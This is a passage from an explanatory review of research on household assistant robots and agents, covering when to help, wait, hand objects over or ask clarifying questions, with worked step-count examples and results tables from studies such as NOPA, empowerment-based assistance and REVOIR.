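NOPA can choose to wait because its candidate subgoals include the original state of the home, so it needs no separate rule for waiting. For any relation from the start of the task, such as "plate in cupboard", NOPA sets p to 1 and L<sub>M</sub> to 0, which makes the time saved 0. If the plate is still in the cupboard, the assistant also needs no steps and changes nothing, so all three terms are 0. When every other subgoal has a negative value, leaving things as they are has the highest value and the assistant stands still. This is why, in the table-setting run described earlier, the assistant was idle until its partner picked up a fork.

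The assistant can also use the same candidates to tidy up. Suppose it has taken a third fork and then determines that the partner needs only two. Putting the fork back saves the partner no time and requires the assistant to walk, but it makes the home more like it was at the start. This makes the bracket in the third term negative, so the term adds value. In the tests, w<sub>m</sub> was 5 and the other weights were 1. If D counts 1 for each object out of place, returning the fork is worthwhile when it takes fewer than five steps.

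The published settings make the assistant less cautious than it is in the 20-step example. NOPA predicts only 15 steps ahead. If a relation appears in a proposed goal but in none of the predicted plans, NOPA sets L<sub>M</sub>, the number of steps the partner would need to reach it, to 100. With L<sub>H</sub> at 8, the first two terms are then positive whenever p is above about 0.09. Counting another 5 for the change to the home raises this threshold only to about 0.14. The assistant could therefore take plates to a table that it considers an unlikely destination, because none of its predictions shows the partner taking them there within 15 steps. A better estimate of L<sub>M</sub> for distant subgoals would make the rule more consistent.

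### What the tests found

Puig and colleagues trained the goal network on 6,000 episodes in five apartments, then tested NOPA on 100 episodes in two apartments not used in training. They ran each episode three times, with a limit of 250 steps. An oracle assistant achieved a speedup of 1.29, meaning that the partner would have needed 2.29 times as many steps alone. NOPA's speedup was lower than the oracle's but higher than that of every other method.

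| Version | How it chooses help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess | Plans for the goal the network considers most likely | Slower than NOPA, especially with a network trained on only 300 episodes |
| Commonest first action | Plans separately for each of NOPA's remaining guesses and takes the action that most plans start with | Slower than NOPA |
| Commonest subgoal | Draws goals at random and pursues the subgoal they most often share | Low speedup |
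| Random goal | Picks one goal at the start and plans for it | Slower than NOPA |
| NOPA without the network | Draws its proposals at random | Much worse at inferring the goal |
| NOPA without inverse planning | Keeps proposals that conflict with the partner's actions | Significantly slower |
| NOPA without the returning term | Sets w<sub>m</sub> to 0 | Slightly slower, with 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home |

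The comparison between NOPA and the version that chooses the most common first action is particularly useful for judging conservative help, because both infer goals in the same way but use those guesses differently. Choosing the most common first action can miss what the plans share, since two plans may both need a plate but begin with different moves. By contrast, NOPA's advantage over the version that uses the single best guess comes partly from better inference and partly from better choice of help.

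NOPA sometimes handed objects over even when the destination was clear. In one episode, it gave an apple to a partner standing next to the fridge, which was quicker than putting it in the fridge.

In the 40 human trials, the ten participants worked alone or with NOPA, the single-best-guess planner or the random-goal planner, without knowing which assistant they had. The three assistants ranked in the same order as they did with the simulated partner.

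These results are from 2023, and the goal network can propose only the kinds of goal it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues still used the planner in their 2026 household tests of MindZero, but the assistant there could see only part of the home, so the speedups are not comparable with the oracle's 1.29.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant can also try to keep as many options as possible open for its partner, without estimating what the partner wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, call this assistance via empowerment. Empowerment measures how much control someone's actions give them over what happens next:

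empowerment = maximum of [H(final state) − H(final state, given the actions)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The final state is the state of the world after a fixed number of steps, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the sequence of actions. The first entropy is high if the person can bring about many different results, and the second is low if each sequence of actions has a predictable result. A door that opens and shuts at random makes the future more varied but gives nobody more control, so it adds nothing to the total.

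When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. If the person can produce four different arrangements of the room in the next ten steps, their empowerment is 2 bits. If moving a chair away from a cupboard raises the number of arrangements to eight, their empowerment rises to 3 bits. The assistant learns to maximize its ordinary reward plus a constant times the person's empowerment.

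In one illustration from Du and colleagues' paper, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two of the others lead to the same place. The robot opens only two doors, one to each place the person can reach, because opening all four would give the person no more options.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The person wanted to reach a particular square, and the assistant could move the blocks. The researchers ran 100 trials of each situation, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

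| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

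The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the less reliable assistants look faster than they were. When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made progress. An empowerment assistant would move the block, because the block limits where the person can go. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the list of goals is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods.

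They also tested a simpler substitute for empowerment with 20 people, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a program that wasn't given the location of the landing site. The program simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured how much the craft's final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the program's reward included this measure, compared with 17% when it didn't. Participants' comments suggest that the program mostly steadied the craft, which made it easier to land but gave them less control over moving left and right.

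When the program gave empowerment too much weight, it kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. A household assistant could make the same mistake by clearing away each place setting as the partner lays it, because an empty table has more uses than a set one.

### Why this did poorly in NOPA's homes

The "empowerment" assistant in the NOPA study applied the idea without calculating the original measure. At every step, it drew 20 goals at random, predicted how the partner would pursue each one and chose the subgoal that appeared most often in those predictions. Its speedup was low, and Puig and colleagues concluded that effective help in these homes requires inferring the goal during the task.

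The likely reason is that this assistant ignored what its partner was doing. Of the 661 possible goals, 630 are about loading a dishwasher or stocking a fridge. If every goal was equally likely to be drawn, about 95% of the draws were of these two types, even while the partner was setting a table. The most common subgoal would then often have been unrelated to the partner's task. NOPA also uses shared subgoals, but it avoids this problem by drawing from the goals that fit the partner's actions.

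The result therefore doesn't show how Du and colleagues' own measure would perform in a home. The benefit would probably be modest, because a person trapped by blocks gains a lot from any opening, whereas a partner in an ordinary kitchen can already reach nearly everything. The partner lacks time, but an assistant guided by empowerment has no reason to fetch forks before salmon.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues extended the method with an empowerment algorithm for settings where a state has too many features to list every possibility. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant helping one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment, to the point where whatever the bystander does leads to the same result. Conservative help for one person may therefore harm others in the household. For example, an assistant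 might keep the kitchen counter clear for the cook by piling everything on the table where a child is doing homework.

### Useless caution and half-finished help

An assistant could avoid nearly all mistakes by hardly ever helping. In *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, Freedman, Levine and colleagues propose a measure that reveals this. They take the effort a person needs to do a task alone and subtract the effort needed to do it with the robot. In their example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie, and with a robot the two need six, so the robot's helpfulness is 3. A robot that does nothing scores 0, however safe it is, and one that keeps dropping the flour scores below 0. They also suggest dividing the score by the highest score that any help could have achieved.

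By that standard, conservative help does reasonably well in the running example. An oracle assistant would put the plates on the right table, or leave them in the cupboard if the forks were going into the dishwasher, saving 0.8 × 10 = 8 steps on average. Handing the plates over saves 4.4 steps, or 55% of the oracle's saving, while guessing the kitchen table achieves about 13%. The NOPA results also support conservative help, since an assistant that could idle and hand things over sped its partner up more than one that always pursued its best guess.

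An assistant can still be too cautious. In Fern and colleagues' kitchen game, where the rules already excluded the worst mistakes, the assistant that started fetching sooner saved more actions than the hesitant one. Conservative help is most valuable when mistakes are serious and the likely goals share useful subgoals. If the goals share no subgoals, a cautious assistant can do little except wait or ask.

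The other half of the objection is that an assistant that often stops before finishing a task will leave plates on counters and ingredients by the stove. NOPA's returning term reduced unnecessary changes and made the help slightly faster. But a change that doesn't affect a speed score can still annoy someone who finds the fork drawer half empty the next morning.

Patel and Chernova provide more direct evidence from three simulated households over several weeks. Their robot, GAP, learns a household's routines and moves objects to where people will want them. The table shows the results with a simulated user controlled by a language model. "Net actions saved" are the actions people could skip minus the extra actions they took to undo the robot's work. "Actions disturbed" are those for which people had to collect an object from somewhere the robot had put it. Both are percentages of the actions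 people would have taken without the robot.

| Robot | Net actions saved | Actions disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| SLaTe-PRO, which carries out the moves it predicts | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK, which keeps relearning the household's habits | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| A language model asked what to move next | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| Oracle assistant | 44.4% | 8.2% |

Clutter can evidently create a lot of extra work for people. They had to take about 2.6 times as many actions with STREAK as they would have alone, and about 2.7 times as many with the plain language model. Both robots' errors compounded, because a misplaced object led to a worse prediction, which led to another misplaced object. The language model was GPT-4o mini, so a current one might do much better.

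GAP moves an object only if it is confident enough, if any earlier steps with that object are complete, and if the person will need it fairly soon. It also learns which placements people tend to accept. When someone undoes a placement, it doesn't repeat that placement for a while. GAP differs from the other robots in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from these limits on when it acts.

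Preparing for goals that people had not yet started was riskier than helping with current ones. Such preparation made up 25.3% of GAP's actions, and 53% of it was correct, compared with 62% of the help with current goals. To leave less clutter, an assistant should therefore be more selective about laying things out in advance.

Even GAP disturbed more than one action in ten. Whether its help was worthwhile depends on how much harder those actions became, which Patel and Chernova did not measure. By their figures, GAP saves people effort overall if finding and moving a misplaced object takes less effort than about two and a half ordinary actions, including the one they would have needed anyway. Moving a cereal bowl from the wrong end of the counter easily meets that condition, but finding one in an unexpected cupboard may not.

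## When to wait and watch

Handing two plates to the partner saves 4.4 steps on average, more than taking them to either table. But the partner is about to carry the forks somewhere, and an assistant that watches where they go may be able to do better. It can calculate what waiting is worth and compare that with helping immediately:

value of waiting = expected value of the best choice after the next observation − what the delay loses

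In the running example, waiting makes any later help worth two steps less. Putting the plates on the right table is then worth 8 steps instead of 10, and handing them over is worth 4 instead of 6. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the assistant can learn from the partner's next steps.

| What the next steps show | Best choice afterwards | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three goals the partner has | Put the plates on the right table | 0.8 × 8 = **6.4** |
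| Only whether the forks are going to the dishwasher | Hand the plates over | 0.8 × 4 = **3.2** |
| The same, but the assistant may then ask which table | Ask, then put the plates there | 0.8 × (8 − 3) = **4.0** |

If the person's next steps will reveal the goal, watching is worth two steps more than handing over the plates now. But if both tables lie in the same direction, watching rules out only the dishwasher. Handing over the plates now is then better, even if the assistant can ask afterwards.

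The assistant often can't tell beforehand how much it will learn by watching. Suppose the next steps reveal the goal with probability r, and otherwise rule out only the dishwasher. Watching is then worth 6.4r + 3.2(1 − r), which is more than 4.4 if r is above 0.375. If the assistant may ask afterwards, r only has to be above about 0.17, because a question can partly make up for what watching didn't reveal.

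### When watching pays

Waiting is useful only if the partner's next actions distinguish the goals well enough to change what the assistant does. Suppose the dishwasher has been ruled out and only the two tables remain. If watching is certain to reveal the right table but loses two steps, waiting is worth 8 steps. Going straight to the likelier table is worth more on average once the probability that it is the right one exceeds 0.89, so the assistant should then act. If the delay lost four steps, the assistant should act once that probability exceeds 0.78.

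Waiting also makes sense only if the help keeps enough of its value in the meantime. With the original probabilities, waiting for an observation that removes all uncertainty is better than handing over the plates immediately only if the delay loses fewer than 4.5 steps. The assistant can reduce this loss by preparing while it watches. If walking to the plate cupboard cuts the loss from two steps to one, the value of waiting rises from 6.4 steps to 7.2.

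Finally, waiting must not obstruct the partner. An assistant that stands in front of the dishwasher to see where the partner is taking the forks may be blocking a possible destination. The partner may also pause to see what the assistant will do, in which case neither learns anything.

### How many times to look

An assistant that can keep watching needs to know when to stop. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) analyze a choice between a known reward and one that the decision maker has to estimate from noisy observations. The decision maker must travel to either reward to collect it, and every moment of delay carries a penalty.

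The gain from another observation is the expected value of the better-looking option afterwards, minus the value of the better-looking option now. It is largest when the two look equally good, because almost any news will then change the choice. After j observations, the gain from the next one can be no more than

σ ÷ √(2π × j × (j + 1))

where σ is the typical error of a single observation. If σ is 10 steps, the second observation is worth at most 2.8 steps, the third 1.6, the fourth 1.2 and the fifth 0.9. An assistant that loses one step per observation should therefore never wait for a fifth, whatever the first four showed.

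This simple limit ignores the penalty for travelling to the chosen option. The full theorem includes it, but applies only if the penalty for one more observation exceeds that for the whole journey. That rarely holds in a home, where a glance is quick and the table is several steps away. Without such a limit, the assistant has to repeat the calculation after each observation. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that delaying was most often the best policy when the options were hard to tell apart at first and the penalty for waiting was small. When the quality of the observations depended on position, it was often best to move somewhere with a better view before deciding. A household assistant could, for example, step out from behind a counter to where it can see both tables.

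The gains shrink steadily only if every observation is equally noisy, but some of a partner's steps reveal more than others. Steps along a shared route don't show which table the partner wants, while the first step after the routes split does. Suppose the routes split just after the assistant's first look, and a second look loses another two steps. Watching twice is then worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 steps, more than handing the plates over now, although a single look was worth only 3.2. An assistant that calculates just one look ahead will miss this. If the tables are side by side, the second look reveals no more than the first, and handing the plates over is still better than watching.

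### Help that loses its value

Waiting can also raise the confidence the assistant needs before it acts. Horvitz's threshold for acting is L ÷ (L + B), where L is the loss from unwanted help and B is the benefit of wanted help. B shrinks as the partner does more of the work alone, but L may stay the same. If L is 8 steps, the threshold is 0.44 when B is 10 steps, 0.50 when B is 8, and 0.80 when B is 2. An assistant whose confidence grows more slowly than this threshold will never act.

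Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe this effect in Protos, a medical program from around 1990. Protos had to recommend whether to treat a patient for a dangerous breathing problem, and it could keep computing to better estimate the probability that the patient had it. At regular intervals, it compared the expected benefit of a better estimate with the harm from later treatment. In one case it stopped after 20 seconds, when further computing was no longer worth the delay. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful in the same case, Protos ran for 40 seconds and stopped because more computing could no longer change its recommendation. It advised against treatment both times. Protos waited in order to compute, but a household assistant that waits in order to observe can stop for the same two reasons.

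*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where the loss from delay grows with every moment, from a deadline, where delay is almost harmless up to a certain point and then very harmful. Setting a table is a case of urgency, since each plate the partner fetches is one the assistant can no longer fetch for them. Reminding a partner who is about to leave that their phone is on the sofa has a deadline. If the partner will reach the door in ten seconds and the reminder takes four, the assistant can watch for six seconds without loss, in case the partner remembers.

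The best action may also change while the assistant waits. By the time it is sure that its partner is setting the table, the partner may already be carrying the plates, leaving the glasses for the assistant to fetch.

### Acting before the goal is clear

Many assistants wait more crudely, doing nothing until their confidence in one prediction of the partner's goal passes a fixed threshold, and then helping as if that goal were certain. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. They argue that the assistant often reaches the threshold too late, because a person may have nearly reached the goal before anyone can be confident what it is. In their feeding study, where people steered a robot arm to pick up a bite of food, a predict-then-act method helped only 31% of the time and took an average of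 29.4 seconds to first reach its threshold.

An assistant can instead act on its whole belief. Suppose a person is steering a robot arm towards one of three cups, to which the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first two are on the left and the third is on the right. A predict-then-act assistant with a threshold of, say, 0.8 does nothing, because no cup is likely enough. But moving one step left has a 0.75 probability of bringing the arm closer to the intended cup and a 0.25 probability of taking it further away, an expected gain of half a step. As the person keeps steering, the assistant becomes more certain which cup they want, and the arm's path bends towards it.

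Under QMDP, the belief-weighted rule that Javdani and colleagues call hindsight optimization, an assistant can move an arm early but wait before putting plates on a table. It waits with the plates because the rule assumes that the goal will be clear a moment later, and plates on the wrong table take eight steps to put right. Postponing a small arm movement gains little, because the movement serves several goals and is easy to reverse.

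Javdani and colleagues report that the method did better than predict-then-act methods in three settings: grasping objects with a remotely controlled arm (10 people), feeding (23) and wrapping gifts (28). People reached their goals faster, gave the robot less input, spent less time idle and collided with it less often. In the grasping study, however, people's ratings were mixed even though they finished sooner with less effort, because some felt that they had given up control of the arm in exchange for speed. People steering a robot notice at once when it departs from their commands, so this objection may matter less in tasks like laying a table together, where the person isn't steering the robot.

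Gift-wrapping is the closest of the three to housework, since the person and robot did separate jobs in the same space. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a task with four boxes in a row between them. The person tied a ribbon round each box and the robot stamped it, in any order, but working on the same box at once was awkward. The robot used the path of the person's arm to estimate which box they were reaching for, then moved towards a nearby box that they probably didn't want.

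Each participant did the task three times: with the belief-weighted robot, with a predict-then-act robot and with one that followed a fixed order. A camera recorded a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. Pellegrinelli and colleagues found fewer collisions and less human idle time with the belief-weighted robot than with the predict-then-act one. The task suits the method well because a robot that is unsure which of two boxes the person wants can safely stamp a third. An assistant with two plates and two possible tables has no third table, though handing the plates to the person is a similar option. The method also treats the person's movements as independent of the robot's, so it can't represent a partner who changes boxes to keep out of the robot's way.

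Acting early also paid off in Fern and colleagues' kitchen game, and there too an early mistake did little damage.

### What people want from timing

So far, waiting has been a matter of steps saved. People also have opinions about an assistant that holds back, and Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, tested three ways of deciding when a robot should help. Eighteen people each prepared food trays with a two-armed robot that acted

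- only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?";
- only when it detected that the person was stuck or slow (reactive help);
- whenever it could do something useful without conflicting with the person's own action (proactive help).

The proactive robot did about half the work. So did the robot that people had to ask, which suggests that they wanted a roughly even split. The reactive robot did little more than the one action per task that the person couldn't do because an object was out of reach. Thirteen people liked the proactive robot best, four preferred the one they had to ask, and one preferred the reactive robot, which 14 people ranked last. Everyone noticed a difference between the proactive and reactive robots, which both chose when to act, and some described the reactive one as "lazy" or "hesitant".

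Speed alone does not explain why people preferred proactive help. It was not significantly faster than reactive help, partly because people moved objects much faster than the robot did. Having to ask for help was slower and left people idle longest in both kinds of task, yet they rated the quality of that collaboration as highly as collaboration with the proactive robot.

The robot in this study knew the task in advance, which makes it a collaborative robot in Patel and Chernova's classification. It was unlikely to bring the wrong thing, so the result shows that people dislike a robot that holds back when it knows what to do. They might well feel differently about one that acts readily but is often wrong. The table also had separate zones for person and robot, and people had to log each step on a tablet, which gave the robot time to keep up.

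Another problem with leaving it to the partner to ask for help is that people put off asking. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) had 20 people assemble a 32-piece model with a robot arm that fetched pieces. The researchers deliberately made the instructions unclear and hid one piece in a box. Anyone who got stuck could call a human assistant outside the room. After realizing they needed help, people took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask, in a task that lasted about 26 minutes. Two never asked. In interviews, 13 mentioned a fear of bothering the other person and seven mentioned a fear of being judged.

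An assistant that waits for a request will often help too late, but one that responds to the first sign of trouble may help too early. Participants showed signs of needing help, such as pausing or looking back and forth between the model and the instructions, for 28% of the task. Yet most of them asked only once or twice, so they must have resolved many of these difficulties alone. A brief pause is weak evidence that someone wants help, while a longer one in which the person stops making progress and starts searching the room is stronger evidence.

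The interviews support the same compromise. Eleven of the 20 participants liked the idea of a robot that steps in unasked, but nine worried that help might come too soon, and some said an expert would want the robot to wait longer. Seven preferred hints to complete help, and five of those wanted the robot to point at the missing piece instead of fetching it. These are opinions about an imagined robot, since all the help in the study came from a person. San Martin and colleagues also suggest that the robot could switch on a light to show that it has noticed a difficulty. The partner could then carry on or accept help, so early detection would be useful without being intrusive.

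When two people are working together, an early offer of help can also interrupt their conversation. *When May I Help You?* examines this with pairs in an escape room, comparing a robot that speaks only when spoken to with one that joins in unprompted.

### How well current models time their help

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether AI models can find the right moment to help without being asked. Its system, ProAgent, uses separate models to decide when to help and how. A small timing model checks new observations about five times a second and chooses whether to stay silent or respond. When it chooses to respond, a larger model that has been following the same scene works out what to say or do. The researchers trained the timing model on about 224,000 sequences from ordinary videos, including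 long stretches in which the right choice was to stay silent.

The robot test had 60 cases, split evenly among guidance during an activity, warnings about mistakes or dangers, and interaction (noticing that someone needed something and engaging with them). The system received a general role, such as helping in a kitchen, but no description of the event to look out for. The timing error is the average number of seconds by which the response was early or late. The outcome score is the share of required events that the system completed correctly, or 0 if they happened in the wrong order.

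| System | Guidance: error, outcome | Warning: error, outcome | Interaction: error, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.28 s, 0.910 | 1.26 s, 0.893 | 1.98 s, 0.849 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 s, 0.821 | 1.62 s, 0.827 | 9.15 s, 0.640 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.56 s, 0.759 | 4.08 s, 0.712 | 11.06 s, 0.676 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.21 s, 0.748 | 2.35 s, 0.719 | 9.03 s, 0.618 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 s, 0.480 | 21.39 s, 0.326 | 10.09 s, 0.189 |

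A timing error of ten seconds would ruin most help with setting a table, because the partner could have fetched the plates by then. The general-purpose models, except Claude Fable 5, did best at warnings. This is plausible because a danger is usually easier to see than a wish for company or advice.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from slow responses rather than poor judgment. In a separate test on 250 video questions, the systems were told what event to wait for and had no time limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash responded within two seconds of the right point in the video 80.0% of the time, GPT-6 73.2% and Claude Fable 5 71.6%, compared with 57.2% for ProAgent's timing model. But when Yang and colleagues ran the commercial models on live video, the models took an average of 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, compared with about one second for ProAgent. This included network delays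 and, for some models, reasoning time. Slowness can't explain every error in the robot test, since Gemini 3 missed the right moment for warnings by less than two seconds.

ProAgent's timing model more often responded too early than too late. Of its 107 errors on the 250 questions, 71 were early responses, 26 were missed moments and ten were late responses. Training it to respond less readily would not necessarily help, because it might then miss more moments. Dispider, another system in the live video test, gave an unneeded response only about once in 20 minutes when it was given just a general role, but it missed nearly every moment when it should have helped.

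Yang and colleagues tested their own system on cases they chose themselves, with only 20 cases per category. They measured whether the response came at the right time with the right content, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish any physical benefit to the person.

### Signs of waiting too long or too little

An assistant is waiting too long if it repeatedly brings plates to a table that has already been set with them. In its log, the belief stops changing several steps before it acts, so the last part of the wait gave it no new information. The partner's behaviour may also change. One of Baraglia's participants reported working more slowly with the reactive robot to give it time to help, and two of San Martin's stared at the robot in frustration while they were stuck. Idle time alone doesn't mean an assistant is waiting too long, since the NOPA assistant also stood still when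 no help was worth giving.

An assistant that waits too little wastes movement. It turns round halfway across the room, puts back what it has just fetched, or does work that the partner then undoes. The clearest sign is that its best guess changes immediately after it commits to an action. For example, if it puts the plates on the kitchen table and the partner turns towards the coffee table one step later, one more look would have saved eight steps.

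A single bad result is weak evidence about whether an assistant's probabilities are accurate. If the assistant hands over the plates when it sees a 0.2 probability that the partner is busy with the dishwasher instead, it should expect the partner to put them aside about one time in five. If this happens twice as often, the assistant is too sure of its guesses, and a waiting rule based on them will make it act too soon.

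## When a question is worth the interruption

An assistant that watches has to make do with whatever the partner's next steps show. A question can settle the matter at once, but in the running example it costs the partner three steps. To decide whether to ask, the assistant compares how well it could do with the answer and without it:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

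*Value of Information* (2026) applies a measure from the decision theory of the early 1960s to AI agents in conversation with people. The agent works out the value of each question it could ask, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest result. It stops asking when no result is above zero.

Suppose the assistant asks "What are the forks for?" and gets a truthful answer. It can then do as well as an oracle assistant, which saves 8.0 steps on average. Without the answer, its best immediate action is to hand over the plates, which saves 4.4 steps on average. The answer therefore saves another 3.6 steps, and subtracting three for the question leaves a net gain of 0.6 steps.

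| Choice | Calculation | Expected steps saved | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: put the plates on the kitchen table | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 | +1.0 | −8 |
| Cautious help: hand the plates over | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 | +4.4 | −2 |
| Ask, then help | 0.8 × 10 − 3 | **+5.0** | −3 |
| Watch, if the next steps reveal the goal | 0.8 × 8 | **+6.4** | 0 |
| Watch, if the next steps rule out only the dishwasher | 0.8 × 4 | +3.2 | 0 |

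If the partner's next steps are sure to reveal the goal, asking is better than acting at once but worse than watching. Asking would be better than watching only if the question took less than 1.6 steps, which it might if the partner is standing idle by the kettle. If the chance that the next steps reveal the goal is below 56%, asking now is better than watching and then handing the plates over. If the assistant can still ask when watching doesn't reveal the goal, asking first is better only when that chance is below 42%.

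Asking is only slightly better than handing over the plates right away, and the advantage depends on getting a useful reply. If the partner says "whatever you like", the assistant has used three steps and learned nothing. If that happens more than one time in six, the assistant does better to hand over the plates without asking.

### Why removing uncertainty is the wrong target

Many assistants use a simpler measure, the entropy of their belief, to decide whether to ask. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues asks whenever this entropy exceeds a scaled penalty for interrupting, and it picks the question it expects to reduce entropy most. Entropy is easy to calculate and doesn't require estimating the value of each action, but it can lead an assistant to ask useless questions.

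Suppose the partner is equally likely to be serving fish or pasta and needs the same two plates for either. Asking which it is removes one bit of uncertainty about the meal, but the assistant will hand over the plates whatever the answer, so the question only reduces the value of its help from 4.4 steps to 1.4.

Questions about the goal can also differ much more in value than in information. "Do you need plates?" removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty but is worth only 0.4 steps, because it can only save the partner from putting aside two unwanted plates, which takes two steps and happens one time in five. "Are you setting the coffee table?" removes 0.88 bits and is worth 2.0 steps, five times as much, because either answer makes it worthwhile to carry the plates to a particular table. If asking takes three steps of the partner's time, neither question is worth asking.

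The mismatch between entropy and the need to ask grows with the number of goals. If the NOPA study's 12 table-setting goals are equally likely, the assistant can start fetching the items they all share without asking, even though the entropy is high, at 3.6 bits.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, proves that an answer can't have negative value before the assistant subtracts a penalty for asking. If the assistant kept its present choice whatever the answer, its expected value would stay the same, because the beliefs it might hold afterwards average out to its current one. Being free to switch when an answer favours another action can't lower that value and may raise it. A question is therefore worth nothing if no answer would make the assistant switch. The proof assumes that asking doesn't change the available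 actions or their values. In a kitchen, the partner either stops to listen or carries on working, and the penalty for asking has to account for both possibilities.

The same paper shows that choosing questions by entropy is a special case of choosing them by value. Entropy is the right criterion if the assistant is rewarded only for assigning a high probability to its partner's true goal, which is not the case when the task is laying a table.

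### REVOIR, step by step

Calculating the value of a question is easy with three goals and a table of numbers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, released in September 2026, does it for requests in ordinary language, where nobody has listed the goals. At each turn it goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the person wants, each in plain words. It can keep earlier hypotheses and drop those that no longer fit.
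2. The model scores from 0 to 10 how well each hypothesis fits the conversation so far. The scores become weights, which serve as the assistant's belief.
3. To value acting now, REVOIR proposes an action, estimates how well it would satisfy the person under each hypothesis, and averages the estimates by weight.
4. To value asking, it proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the answers that people with different intentions would give, updates the weights after each simulated answer, and values the best action it could then take. It averages these values and subtracts the costs of reading the question and writing the answer.
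5. It asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting now. Otherwise it acts.

After a real answer, the method starts again from step 1. With the forks, it would ask, because asking scores 5.0 and handing over the plates scores 4.4.

That would be a mistake if the partner were about to walk to one of the tables, because watching is then worth 6.4. REVOIR doesn't have watching as an option. It assumes that the assistant does all the physical work, so there is nothing to learn from the person's movements. In shared housework both sides act, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

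### Breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

REVOIR's household test uses a benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), built for assistants that know the task but not how the person likes it done. In a simulated home described in text, the assistant prepares one of eight breakfasts, such as toast and coffee, for one of 16 simulated people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk, iced tea or cereal in the bowl before the milk, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. A language model plays the person and answers the assistant's questions. Small programs then check which of the relevant preferences the assistant satisfied, and they count every preference about tea as failed if the assistant never makes the tea.

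All the assistants below use the language model Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. "Familiar" people are those whose data the researchers used for training or as examples.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Same, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model, free to ask | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
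| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Told all preferences in advance | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model, which satisfied 43% to 44%. The 56% is the fairer figure because the 59% is for familiar people, whose profiles were among the 12 examples in REVOIR's prompt. For them, the task was partly to recognize a profile already in its prompt.

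Even an assistant given every preference satisfied only about two thirds of them, because it left out steps such as buttering the toast. For new people, REVOIR with examples closed about three quarters of the gap between never asking and knowing every preference. Asking before every action was less effective, partly because, as Patel and colleagues observed, the assistant wasted questions on things it could check itself, such as whether the stove was at medium heat.

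Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested two ways of representing the belief about a person's tastes. One gives weights to complete profiles of those tastes, and the other keeps a separate probability for each of 16 single preferences, such as "drinks coffee with milk". Both versions used the same decision rule and asked roughly two questions. Without examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than the untrained model, while the version with single preferences satisfied 49% to 52%. Most of the gain without examples therefore came from the form of the belief rather than from calculating the value of questions. The prompt for single preferences also lists kinds of preference to consider, including cooking fat, toppings, side dishes and drinks, which may have helped.

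The test also shows little about how well REVOIR accounts for a person's patience. The penalty per question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, because the earlier assistants had ignored the burden of questions. With so small a penalty, REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that another answer would hardly improve breakfast. Some of those estimates may have been wrong, since the method looks only one question ahead and can miss two questions that are useful only together. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, which should have favoured the other assistants, since they could ask at any point.

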